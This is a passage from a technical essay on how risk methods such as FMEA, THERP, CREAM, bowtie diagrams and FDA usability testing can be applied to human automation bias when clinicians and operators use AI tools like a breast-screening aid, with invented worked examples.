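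The two stages are harder to separate in a driver's behaviour than on paper. A companion paper, *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025), evaluates the probability of false recognition from take-overs that come later than 1.77 seconds when a hazard is present. But a driver who notices the request at once can also exceed that limit through an error of judgement, if she waits to see whether the car will cope, like the driver in the parking example. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a Dutch study of displays and controls in automated cars, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that slow responses may come from fatigue or inattention.

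Their own analysis concerns mode confusion, a mismatch between what the driver believes about the system and what it is doing. They give three causes:

- The driver misperceives the system's behaviour. She thinks that the cruise control is slowing for traffic ahead, when the car is only losing speed on a hill.
- She has wrong knowledge of how the system works, for instance that emergency braking reacts to animals when it detects only vehicles.
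- She misjudges what the system's limits mean for safety, and takes her eyes off the road because she does not realise that it cannot handle complex merging traffic.

The first two causes correspond closely to the false beliefs about state and behaviour in France's extension of STPA. Analysts can also combine the methods. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues note that ISO 21448 lists STPA as a suitable technique. But they find that the two use terms differently and that STPA has no systematic way to specify the driving conditions.

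### Failure modes and the detection score

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of ways each component or process step could fail. For every failure mode, the team records the causes and effects and then gives three scores, commonly from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. A high detection score means the failure is likely to escape notice before it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

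Hospitals have used FMEA on radiotherapy planning software in which an AI system outlines the tumour and nearby organs and staff check the result. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes an analysis by Nealon and colleagues that found 290 failure modes in one such tool. The largest group occurred in the steps where staff edit, review and upload the outlines. FMEA can therefore uncover weaknesses in human review, but problems arise when a team relies on that same review to justify a low detection score elsewhere in the table.

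Suppose a team scores the failure "tool leaves a visible cancer unmarked". If it bases the detection score on how often a radiologist working alone overlooks such cancers, the score will overstate the chance that the radiologist catches the failure. This failure happens only when the radiologist is using the tool, and in the invented example from the start, the radiologist's reliance on the tool doubled the rate of overlooked cancers.

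Improving one score can also worsen another. Suppose the team scores severity 9, occurrence 4 and detection 3, for a product of 108. The developer then improves the tool so that it misses fewer cancers, and the team lowers occurrence to 2 and the product to 54. But the radiologist now sees the tool fail less often and checks it less. If her detection score worsens to 6, the product is 108 again, and the 54 in the team's table shows an improvement that did not take place.

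*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was right, they rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent correctly and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. A team that based its detection score on the radiologists' overall accuracy would therefore overestimate how often they catch the AI's errors, which is what the score is meant to measure. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of the last 40 images, so the results do not supply the right score for a real tool.

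Review can also introduce errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision and followed the computer's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. The detection column cannot record this kind of error, because it allows for only two outcomes of a check: catching a failure or missing it.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested the detection step directly. Five medical physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated plans for prostate radiotherapy. Two plans had a wrong prescription, and four had a wrong safety margin, the extra tissue around the target that allows for movement and imprecision. The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. Two physicists missed all four margin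 errors because they did not check margins. The other three found all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins.

No single detection score describes these results. The score would be 10 for the two who never looked and 1 for the other three. But FMEA has no score for false alarms, and a clinic whose reviewers object to most correct plans will probably start to ignore the objections. The errors mattered clinically, because the median dose reaching at least 98 per cent of the prostate target, measured against the correct target area, was 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

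Court and colleagues had entered the wrong margins by hand to imitate a user's mistake, and the software applied them as instructed. The study therefore shows little about automation bias. Part of the difficulty was that margins are hard to measure in three dimensions. All five reviewers came from one institution. The physicists proposed default margins for each hospital and an alert when someone changes them as better protection. Both measures act before the plan exists and do not depend on a later reviewer.

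### From a failure of the AI to misuse or disuse

An FMEA table can list the AI's failures and the user's failures separately, without showing how they connect. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose starting with the interactions between the two. The analyst draws what the person and the machine each do as two parallel cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where one passes something to the other. The analyst then assigns generic failure modes to each of these interactions, rewrites them for the application, and traces them back to causes and forward to effects.

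The generic failure modes come from two sets of questions. One set concerns the machine's output: how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input gives the same output, whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The other set concerns whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or neglects it (disuse).

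Their example is an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. When an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, the system recommends where to fit it in. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. For the step where the controller reads the recommendation, the analyst finds that the proposed order might keep changing, or that the controller might not understand it or might take too long to do so.

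Larwood and colleagues trace the effects and causes of the second of these failures. A controller who repeatedly receives incomprehensible recommendations may stop reading them (disuse) or follow them without understanding them (misuse). They find two possible technical causes. The data may be at the edge of the conditions for which the designers built the system, or the recommendation may change with small changes in the data. The designer could make the system warn controllers when it nears the edge of those conditions, and the airport could watch for controllers who accept or reject an unusual number of recommendations.

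This treats the user's response as an effect of the AI's failure, a link that the detection score lacks. It also shows that one fault in the AI can lead to opposite biases, as with the marks and missing marks on the radiologist's screen. Analysts cannot tell from the method which bias is more likely, or when a controller would move from one to the other. Larwood and colleagues present the example as an illustration, and did not try the method on a real system or compare its results with another method's.

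### Whether the words or the people find the hazards

The main objection to all these methods is that they help a team find only the problems it can already imagine. The guide word MORE leads a team to identify automation bias only if someone on the team knows that people tend to defer to machines. A team without that knowledge could work through every guide word and conclude that the radiologist needs more training. The failure-mode lists contain more knowledge but have the same limit, because an air traffic specialist cannot learn from the word "misuse" what form the misuse will take. The scores also depend on the team. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* calls FMEA "by nature subjective", since it reflects the experience and bias of whoever carries it out.

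Defenders reply that analysts find hazards through discussion, which the guide word only starts. All the participants in Menon and Rainer's first workshop considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator should stop leading at that stage and just take notes. The mix of people may also matter. The pupils noticed the robot's lack of respect for cultural diversity sooner than the researchers had, which Menon and colleagues attribute partly to the difference between the groups.

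The reply is plausible, but it greatly weakens the case for the guide words. If participants find the hazards through discussion, the choice of participants matters more than the choice of words, and five developers from the same office will gain little from the discussion or the words. An unprompted discussion of the same length might work just as well, and nobody can rule that out without running the workshop both with and without the words. For the screening tool, the most valuable participant may be a radiologist who has used a similar product for a year and can describe what she does with unmarked images at the end of a long shift.

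## Giving biased judgement a probability (human reliability analysis and bowties)

A team can leave a workshop with dozens of hazards and no good way to decide which to tackle first. FMEA scores rank them roughly, but a hospital can't use a detection score of 6 to estimate how many cancers its radiologists will overlook. Practitioners of human reliability analysis (HRA) want such estimates because they think money and staff should go to the largest risks. An analyst who suspects a bias therefore has to treat it like any other event and identify its causes, the barriers that might stop it and, where possible, its probability.

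*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems* cites a definition of human reliability analysis (HRA) that covers any method of estimating human reliability, and notes that analysts mostly use HRA in industries where major accidents can happen. In nuclear power, HRA supplies the human part of a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each kind of accident is. Bye (2026) notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts can use records of similar pumps to find how likely a pump is to fail, but for a person they estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that someone fails at a defined task under stated conditions.

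### HEART and its multipliers

One of the simplest ways to estimate this probability is HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, which Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst chooses the type of task from a table, which gives a nominal error probability for good conditions. The analyst then lists the conditions that make errors more likely, such as inexperience. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

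error probability = nominal value × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route in a plant that may soon close. The nominal value for this type of task is 0.003.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assessed proportion | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
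| The task requires the opposite of the usual technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Multiplying 0.003 by the five factors gives 0.27, so the operator would fail about once in four attempts. The calculation also shows where to spend money. A procedure that matched the operator's usual technique would remove the factor of 6 and cut the probability to about 0.045, while perfect morale would only cut it to 0.24.

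In this list, the condition closest to automation bias is misjudging the risk, because the radiologist in the screening example thinks an unmarked image is safer than it is. In the invented figures from the start, she overlooks 20 per cent of the cancers the tool misses when she reads alone. If the analyst assesses the proportion of the effect at one third, the factor is (4 − 1) × 1/3 + 1 = 2, and she overlooks 40 per cent when she uses the tool. A more pessimistic colleague who assesses the proportion at two thirds gets a factor of 3 and a rate of 60 per cent, and HEART offers no way to tell which analyst is right.

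The formula also cannot represent a condition that reduces errors, because the factor can never fall below 1. The tool improves the radiologist's reading on many images, so the analyst would need a separate calculation for the cancers that the tool marks. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions do not influence each other, but a radiologist who is behind schedule probably relies on the tool more.

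### Automation bias as a form of dependence

HEART treats the bias as raising the radiologist's own error rate. But automation bias is dangerous because her errors fall on the same images as the tool's. An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has formulas for this kind of dependence.

THERP analysts draw an event tree, in which each step of a task branches into success and failure, and multiply the probabilities along each path. If one failure makes the next more likely, multiplying the separate probabilities gives a result that is too low. THERP therefore replaces the later probability with a higher one. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out its five levels. In the formulas, p is the probability that the later task fails when the earlier one has no influence on it:

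- zero dependence: p
- low dependence: (1 + 19p)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6p)/7
- high dependence: (1 + p)/2
- complete dependence: 1

Yang and Park show that these are versions of a single formula, a + (1 − a)p, where the weight a is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 per cent. For automation bias, the formula can be read to mean that the radiologist goes along with the tool's error in a share a of cases and reads the image as if the tool were not there in the rest. THERP's handbook applies the formulas to successive human tasks, so using them for an AI's error followed by a person's error extends the method.

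Suppose the AI misses 5 per cent of cancers and the radiologist alone misses 10 per cent. The table shows how many cancers both would miss.

| Dependence | Radiologist's miss rate after a miss by the AI | Share of all cancers that both miss | Joint misses per 10,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.73% | 73 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 1.14% | 114 |
| High | 55% | 2.75% | 275 |
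| Complete | 100% | 5% | 500 |

An analyst who assumes independence would expect 50 joint misses, but under high dependence there are 275. The tool may still be worth having, because the radiologist would miss 1,000 of the 10,000 cancers without it, and even under complete dependence she would miss only 500 if she acted on every correct mark. Under high dependence, algorithm aversion would cancel the tool's benefit if it led her to dismiss about 8 per cent of the correct marks.

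Dependence also affects which controls help most. If training halves the radiologist's own miss rate to 5 per cent, joint misses per 10,000 cancers fall from 50 to 25 under independence, but only from 275 to about 263 under high dependence. Lowering the dependence from high to low instead would prevent about 200 joint misses. THERP analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related in function and place, and how soon one follows the other. A tool's result that appears beside the image as the radiologist starts to read suggests a high level. Making her record her own reading first, as in the STPA example, would support a lower one.

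Some of the dependence has nothing to do with bias. A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for both the tool and the radiologist to detect, even if she never looks at the tool's result. Such tumours violate conditional independence, the assumption that the AI's errors and the person's are unrelated among patients who have the disease. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) lists this assumption among the standard ones in research on people working with AI.

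Having radiologists read the same images with and without the tool can separate the two sources of dependence. In the earlier example, the radiologist misses 20 per cent of the cancers the tool missed when she reads alone, and 40 per cent when she reads with the tool. If she misses 10 per cent of cancers in general, the weight a is about 11 per cent without the tool and 33 per cent with it. Only the increase is automation bias, so hiding the tool's result could remove no more than that.

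*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* also classifies decisions by whether the person's first judgement was right. It associates automation bias with cases where the person was right at first, but the AI was wrong and so was the final decision. When both were wrong at first, it names complacency as the bias that contributes to the wrong final decision. When a person who was wrong overrides an AI that was right, it names self-anchoring, which means sticking to one's own first judgement. An analyst can give each case its own branch in an event tree, but only if the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's.

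Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, observe that the root causes of dependence between human errors often lie in shared organisational or design factors, which researchers have explored too little. For instance, a manager who requires radiologists to read more images per hour makes both the first reader and the colleague who does the second reading more likely to miss a cancer.

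### Where the weights come from

The weights of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent look more precise than they are. According to Yang and Park, THERP's developers chose them without a documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. They measured how often students failed at a step after failing at an earlier one, and compared that rate with an assumed basic error rate of 0.001. For eight pairs of steps, the estimated weight ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, above THERP's values for low and moderate dependence. If that held for AI, analysts who choose those levels would underestimate how often errors occur together.

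There are too few data to support that conclusion. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both steps failed, and a pair with no joint failure would have scored zero. The assumed basic rate also pushes the estimates up. In one pair, students who had failed the earlier step failed the later one 53 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of 53 per cent. But students failed the later step in a third of all trials, and using that as the basic rate would give a weight of 30 per cent. The right figure probably lies in between, since the overall rate already includes some dependence. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

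### The second generation: from error rates to context

HEART and THERP treat a person rather like a machine part whose failure rate rises in bad conditions. Second-generation methods start from the situation and the operator's thinking. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) names CREAM and ATHEANA as the main examples.

Erik Hollnagel published CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, in 1998. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine working conditions, including available time, training and the number of simultaneous goals. The analyst then counts how many conditions improve reliability and how many reduce it. These two counts determine the person's level of control over the task, and each level has a range of error probabilities.

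| Mode of control | How the person chooses the next action | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | With time to consider wider aims | 0.0005% to 1% |
| Tactical | Mostly by following a planned procedure | 0.1% to 10% |
| Opportunistic | By habit or superficial features of the situation | 1% to 50% |
| Scrambled | Haphazardly | 10% to 100% |

A radiologist who reads every image in a set order works in the tactical mode, while one who looks only where the tool has placed marks is closer to the opportunistic mode. The error ranges for the modes are wide and overlap, so a radiologist whose own error rate is 10 per cent could be in any of three modes.

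CREAM also classifies causes as individual, technological or organisational. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, a summary of the method, divides the individual causes into specific cognitive functions, temporary characteristics of the person and permanent ones. Fatigue would be a temporary characteristic, and a lasting tendency to defer to machines would be a permanent one. The analyst traces links from causes to consequences, much as an STPA analyst does when writing a loss scenario.

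The analyst would account for an AI tool when rating the condition that covers the interface and decision aids, on a scale from supportive to inappropriate. This rating applies to the whole activity, but the screening tool is supportive when it marks a cancer and misleading when it leaves one unmarked, and the analyst needs to separate these cases. Bedford and Bayley point out that CREAM treats tasks as independent once the analyst has fixed the conditions, so an error by the tool on one image cannot raise the radiologist's error probability on that image. To account for this effect, an analyst could do separate calculations for images the tool gets right and images it gets wrong.

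The probabilities also differ between versions of the method. Bedford and Bayley compared the basic version with the extended one, which assigns probabilities to 13 specific types of error. All 13 probabilities fell within the basic version's range for the same ratings in fewer than 1 per cent of the 31,104 possible combinations of ratings. Hollnagel had presented his figures as plausible, not definitive. In a 2012 disclaimer in *CREAM*, he calls his method "obsolete", partly because it examines the human separately from the rest of the system.

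ATHEANA was developed largely to address errors of commission. Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a combination of technical and working conditions that makes the wrong action look right. An unsigned wiki page, *human reliability analysis*, suggests using the method for wrong AI recommendations, and it suits them well. An analyst of the screening tool might describe a context in which the tumour lies in dense tissue, the tool does not mark it, and the radiologist is near the end of a long shift. If this context applies to 1 cancer in 100, and she misses 70 per cent of those, then 70 of every 10,000 cancers are missed in this context alone. Her average miss rate of 10 per cent would not show this concentration of risk in a few images.

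Both methods still require the analyst to know why people make mistakes. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-2114, 2016) gathers that knowledge from thousands of papers and reports. It divides mental work into five functions and, for each, lists the immediate causes of failure, the mental mechanisms behind them and the factors that influence those mechanisms. The examples in the table are invented.

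| Function | How reliance on the tool could lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Detecting and noticing | The radiologist never looks at the unmarked area |
| Understanding and sensemaking | She sees a shadow but takes it for normal tissue because the tool left it unmarked |
| Decisionmaking | She suspects cancer but decides against a recall because the tool disagrees |
| Action | She means to recall the woman but confirms the all-clear that the software has already filled in |
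| Teamwork | She clears a doubtful image because she expects the second radiologist to check it |

All five failures lead to the same wrong all-clear, but they need different remedies. Hiding the marks at first might make her look at the whole image, but it would not stop her from leaving the decision to a colleague. The framework does not give the analyst a probability for each failure. The NRC designed it as the basis for a newer method, IDHEAS, and for experienced crews who follow written procedures in a control room. A radiologist often works alone and relies more on judgement. The NRC is also still working on dependence, and in November 2025 it published a notice about IDHEAS guidance on the subject (Joshi, 2026, *Comment on Research Information Letter Report*).

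### Bowties

Analysts who lack reliable probabilities can still lay out causes and barriers in a bowtie diagram. They put an unwanted event in the middle, with lines fanning out to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They mark preventive barriers on the lines from the causes, and on the right they add mitigations that could limit the harm if the event happens.

Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, combined a literature review with a bowtie analysis of automation bias in clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. They examined how over-reliance on this software causes the bias, and the bias's consequences. Their preventive measures apply while the AI model is being designed, and their mitigations apply after a hospital has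 begun to use it. They want developers, clinicians and regulators to share the work. They did not measure how well any of the barriers perform, and leave that to future research.

In an invented bowtie for the screening tool, the central event might be that the radiologist accepts the absence of a mark on an image that shows a cancer.

| Side of the bowtie | Cause or consequence | Barrier or mitigation |
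|---|---|---|
| Left | She sees the tool's result before reading the image | The screen hides the result until she has recorded her reading |
| Left | She never hears about cancers the tool missed | The service reports later cancers back to her |
| Left | She has too many images to read per hour | The service limits the hourly number |
| Right | The woman is about to receive a wrong all-clear | A second radiologist reads the image without marks |
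| Right | The cancer grows until the next appointment | The letter tells women which symptoms to report before then |

Abdelwanis and colleagues put the bias at the centre of their diagram. This brings all its causes together in one place, and a hospital could reuse the diagram for several products. But it has the same weakness as the analysis by Hagiwara and colleagues, who listed biases as hazards. A bias is always present to some degree, so there is no moment at which it "happens" and the mitigations take over. By contrast, the radiologist's acceptance of a missing mark is an event, so a hospital can count it and check how often each barrier stops it.

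With counts added, the bowtie can be used to calculate how many women receive a wrong all-clear. Of 10,000 cancers, the AI misses 500, and under high dependence the radiologist overlooks 275 of these. If a second radiologist who works alone would overlook half of the 275, about 138 women receive a wrong all-clear. If she sees the same unmarked screen and is also highly dependent on it, her miss rate rises to 75 per cent and the total rises to 206. The bowtie diagram shows the same barriers in both cases. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag, so the higher figure may be more realistic when colleagues share a screen.

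### Old multipliers and new tools

One objection is that the multipliers have little to do with AI. They come largely from older industrial tasks and expert judgement, and the full data behind HEART's multipliers have never been published. Isolating a pipe in a plant has little in common with a radiologist's task of weighing her own reading against a machine's. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) also objects that most HRA methods treat workload, time pressure and experience as fixed multipliers, although these factors interact and change as an event unfolds. Better numbers would not solve this problem, because it lies in the structure of the models.

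Trust in an AI tool changes in this way. As in the FMEA example, a radiologist may check a better tool less, so the AI's error rate and the degree of dependence are not separate inputs. If a developer halves the tool's miss rate in the example from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the radiologist's dependence rises from moderate to high as a result, the share of cancers that both miss increases from 1.14 to 1.38 per cent. Stein points out that reviewers with months to examine a document can still grow used to accepting the AI's output, whereas CREAM counts ample time in favour of reliability.

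Defenders of HRA can answer that an analyst who leaves out a number for dependence is still making an estimate. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the radiologist's sets the dependence to zero, which is the most optimistic choice short of assuming that she is especially alert to the tool's errors. An analyst who is unsure of the level can try several. If a hospital will accept joint misses of up to 1 per cent of cancers, the screening tool passes under zero and low dependence and fails under moderate and high. The hospital can test its own radiologists to find out which side of the limit it is on, which matters more than the exact level of dependence. Borrowing a figure from another setting would be risky because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, the strength of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

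This answer justifies using HRA to compare designs and to find which assumptions matter, but not quoting a result such as 2.75 per cent as a forecast.

Researchers applying HRA to AI are mostly still working out which questions to ask. Bye argues that HRA methods still apply if they start from the human, because the person's role matters and not the technology behind it. He doubts that AI will add ways of failing beyond those of ordinary automation. This is plausible for a tool that marks images, but less so for a language model that can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The wiki page on HRA proposes failing to detect such an invented answer as a new type of human failure, alongside following wrong advice and overriding correct advice.

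Stein thinks the question to ask about AI in safety reviews is, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" THERP's formulas estimate the probability that nobody does. Even at low dependence, that probability is at least 5 per cent, however skilled the person checking is. Bye notes that an AI that is right 94 per cent of the time may be good enough for some uses, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. If a person checked an AI that is wrong 6 per cent of the time, at least 0.3 per cent of cases would still go wrong, about 3,000 times the required rate.

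Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active. In THERP's terms, the aim would be to lower the dependence by deliberately making the AI less reliable. This would help only if the operators caught more additional errors than the bad advice caused.

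## Finding biased use by testing with real users

An analyst who uses HEART or THERP takes the strength of a bias from a handbook. Usability engineers prefer to watch the intended users work with the product. They think nobody can predict by analysis alone how far people will rely on a machine, because that depends on the screen, the workload and how the machine has performed recently. FDA points out in its 2016 guidance that methods such as FMEA involve no actual users. It considers the probability of a use error so hard to determine that manufacturers should judge use errors by the severity of the harm instead.

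### From a list of tasks to a final test

Desk work still comes first, because it tells testers which situations to set up. Manufacturers of medical devices call this step a use-related risk analysis. They break the use of the device into tasks and ask what a user could do wrong in each and what harm could follow. FDA's example is a blood glucose meter with seven tasks, the last three of which are to read the value, interpret it and decide what to do. These three happen mostly in the user's head, as do most of the tasks in breast screening. An invented analysis of the screening tool might include these entries:

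| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole image | The radiologist looks only at the marked areas | A cancer grows untreated | Yes |
| Judge each mark | She dismisses a correct mark | A cancer grows untreated | Yes |
| Record the decision | She confirms an all-clear that the software has filled in | A cancer grows untreated | Yes |
| Export the monthly statistics | She chooses the wrong month | None to the patient | No |

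During development, the manufacturer runs formative tests to improve the design. These can be informal, with employees taking part and participants thinking aloud while they try out a mock-up. The final validation test is stricter. It tests the finished design under realistic conditions and covers every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, however rarely that happens. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Employees are normally excluded, and participants normally don't think aloud, because doing so changes their behaviour. The rule against thinking aloud is especially important when testing for automation bias, since a radiologist who has to explain each all-clear will probably look harder at the image.

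Testers then trace every error to its cause by comparing what they saw with what the participant says afterwards. Suppose three radiologists clear the same image, which shows a cancer that the tool didn't mark. The log shows that one never enlarged the area. Another enlarged it but mistook the cancer for normal tissue. The third believed that the tool had found nothing, when it had failed to process the image. A clear "not analysed" message would help only the third. Interviews have limits because, as FDA notes, users sometimes don't notice their errors or can't explain them.

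FDA prefers design changes to warnings and training, and it does not accept a promise of extra training without evidence that the training works. One of its examples of a safer design is automating a function where users make errors. As Bainbridge pointed out, the user then has the new task of checking the automation, so the manufacturer has to analyse and test that task too.

FDA may not always ask for validation test results. Under guidance from May 2026, a new device with critical tasks no longer automatically requires validation data in the application (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). The manufacturer also considers how long people have used similar interfaces safely, how complex the interface is and whether existing risk controls are adequate. The guidance associates complexity with programming, connections and many steps. A tool that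 draws marks on an image is simple by this measure, but people can still rely on it too heavily. A manufacturer could therefore conclude that it doesn't need to submit test data for a product whose main risk is automation bias. Lenz advises companies to have the results ready anyway, because in her experience FDA's reviewers expect to see them.

### What the standards say about overtrust

The risk management standard ISO 14971 sets out the overall process. IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), covers usability as far as it affects safety. The earlier 2007 edition did not apply to clinical decisions about the use of a device, and the radiologist's all-clear could well have counted as one.

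Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, think IEC's usability standards have probably made patients safer, but object that they concentrate on the user interface. In one of IEC's examples, a user disregards a warning symbol and lets a portable device run out of battery, which IEC attributes to the symbol not being conspicuous enough. Strigini and Gadala add that the cause may be alert fatigue, which a more conspicuous symbol could make worse. They also criticise the standards for leaving largely implicit how people adapt to automation. For example, a radiologist can come to rely on the absence of computer-generated marks as a sign that a scan is normal, even when the display is easy to read.

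The AI supplement to ISO 14971 deals with this more directly. BSI/AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that manufacturers may fail to identify hazards because they lack experience with similar technology. According to Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), the supplement uses the term "overtrust" for users' tendency to depend on a technology even when circumstances should make them sceptical. It lists four conditions that encourage it:

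- Users have too much confidence in the application's ability.
- They think the risks are lower than they are.
- They have a heavy workload.
- They have little confidence in their own ability.

In June 2026, ISO published a successor, ISO/TS 24971-2. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that the document's table of hazards includes overtrust, along with subjects such as data quality and overfitting. The table gives possible sequences of events, harms and risk controls. NSF's main criticism is that the document lists concerns for manufacturers but rarely explains how to measure them. BSI notes that it also does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. IEC is still preparing a further part of the usability standard, *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices*,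 for devices that use AI.

The four conditions are more useful as test variables than as table entries. Testers can ask participants how many cancers they think the tool misses, tell some of them that a second radiologist will check their work, vary the pace, and include trainees. A manufacturer that tests only for overtrust would not find out whether radiologists dismiss the tool's correct marks.

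### Seeding errors

An ordinary usability test can miss automation bias. If the tool is right about every test image, a radiologist who accepts all its results will also be right every time. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) therefore wants tests to include cases where the AI fails as well as cases where it works. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, HFES also asks testers to account for low vigilance and competing tasks.

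Testers can seed errors by including cases where they know the AI is wrong and the participants do not. They also need a condition without AI for comparison, and they need to record whether participants checked the AI's output, because participants can answer correctly without checking. A radiologist who glances at an image the AI left unmarked and clears a healthy woman is right, but the same glance could have missed a tumour.

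For the screening tool, an invented test plan could look like this:

| Part of the test | Plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two groups of 15 screening radiologists from outside the company | They represent the intended users |
| Images | 200 archived images per person, with known outcomes | Testers know the right answer, and no patient is at risk |
| Seeded misses | 20 cancers that the tool really missed for one group, 4 for the other | Shows whether people check less when errors are rare |
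| Other cases | 20 cancers with correct marks, 20 healthy women with false marks, the rest healthy and unmarked | Shows whether people dismiss correct marks or accept false ones |
| Comparison | Everyone reads the same images without the tool, at least a month apart, and half start with the tool | Separates the tool's influence from the difficulty of the image |
| Workload | Half the images at the reader's own pace, half at the pace of the clinic's busiest day | Shows whether time pressure increases reliance |
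| Records | Decision, time per image, areas enlarged | Shows whether the reader checked |
| Interview | Neutral questions about each error, after the last session | Helps to find causes without giving away the seeded errors |

The test should use cancers the tool has actually missed, since errors that testers invent may be easier or harder to notice. Participants need the same training as future users, and FDA wants some time to pass between training and test because people forget. Reminding participants just before the session that the tool misses cancers would make them unusually watchful.

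Testers have to adjust the results for how often the tool misses cancers in practice. Suppose the group with 20 seeded misses, which makes 300 readings of these images in each condition, overlooks 60 cancers without the tool and 120 with it. On the 20 cancers with correct marks, the group overlooks 30 without the tool and 12 with it. In total, it overlooks 90 without the tool and 132 with it, so the tool appears to do harm. But the tool missed half of the cancers in the test, compared with one in ten in the invented example from the start. Among 1,000 cancers in practice, radiologists using the tool would overlook 20 more of the 100 it misses and 54 fewer of the other 900, which is 34 fewer in total.

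HFES wants developers of safety-critical AI to show that it is at least as safe as manual work, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. On a strict reading, the screening tool fails this criterion, because radiologists do worse with it on the images it gets wrong. Strigini and Gadala describe the same pattern, in which a device lowers the total risk but shifts some of it onto other patients. A manufacturer that reports only the total would hide the added risk from the women whose cancers the tool tends to miss.

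### What 15 participants can show

If each user has a probability p of making a certain error during the test, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them avoid it.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Chance with 30 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
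| 1 in 10 | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 79% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 26% | 299 |

A test with 15 people is therefore likely to reveal common errors but miss rare ones. FDA warns that the assumptions behind such formulas don't hold in practice, because users differ in how likely they are to run into a problem and one problem can affect the chance of another. It bases its minimum on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Across 100 samples of 15 users, testing revealed 97 per cent of the known problems on average and 90 per cent in the worst sample. A user's tendency to trust the tool may be harder to observe than a confusing menu.

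Seeing an error in a test also reveals little about how often it happens. If three of 15 participants make an error, the observed rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 48 per cent. Even if none of the 15 makes the error, as many as 18 per cent of users could be prone to it. FDA intends the validation test to find out which part of the interface led to the error and why, not to measure error rates.

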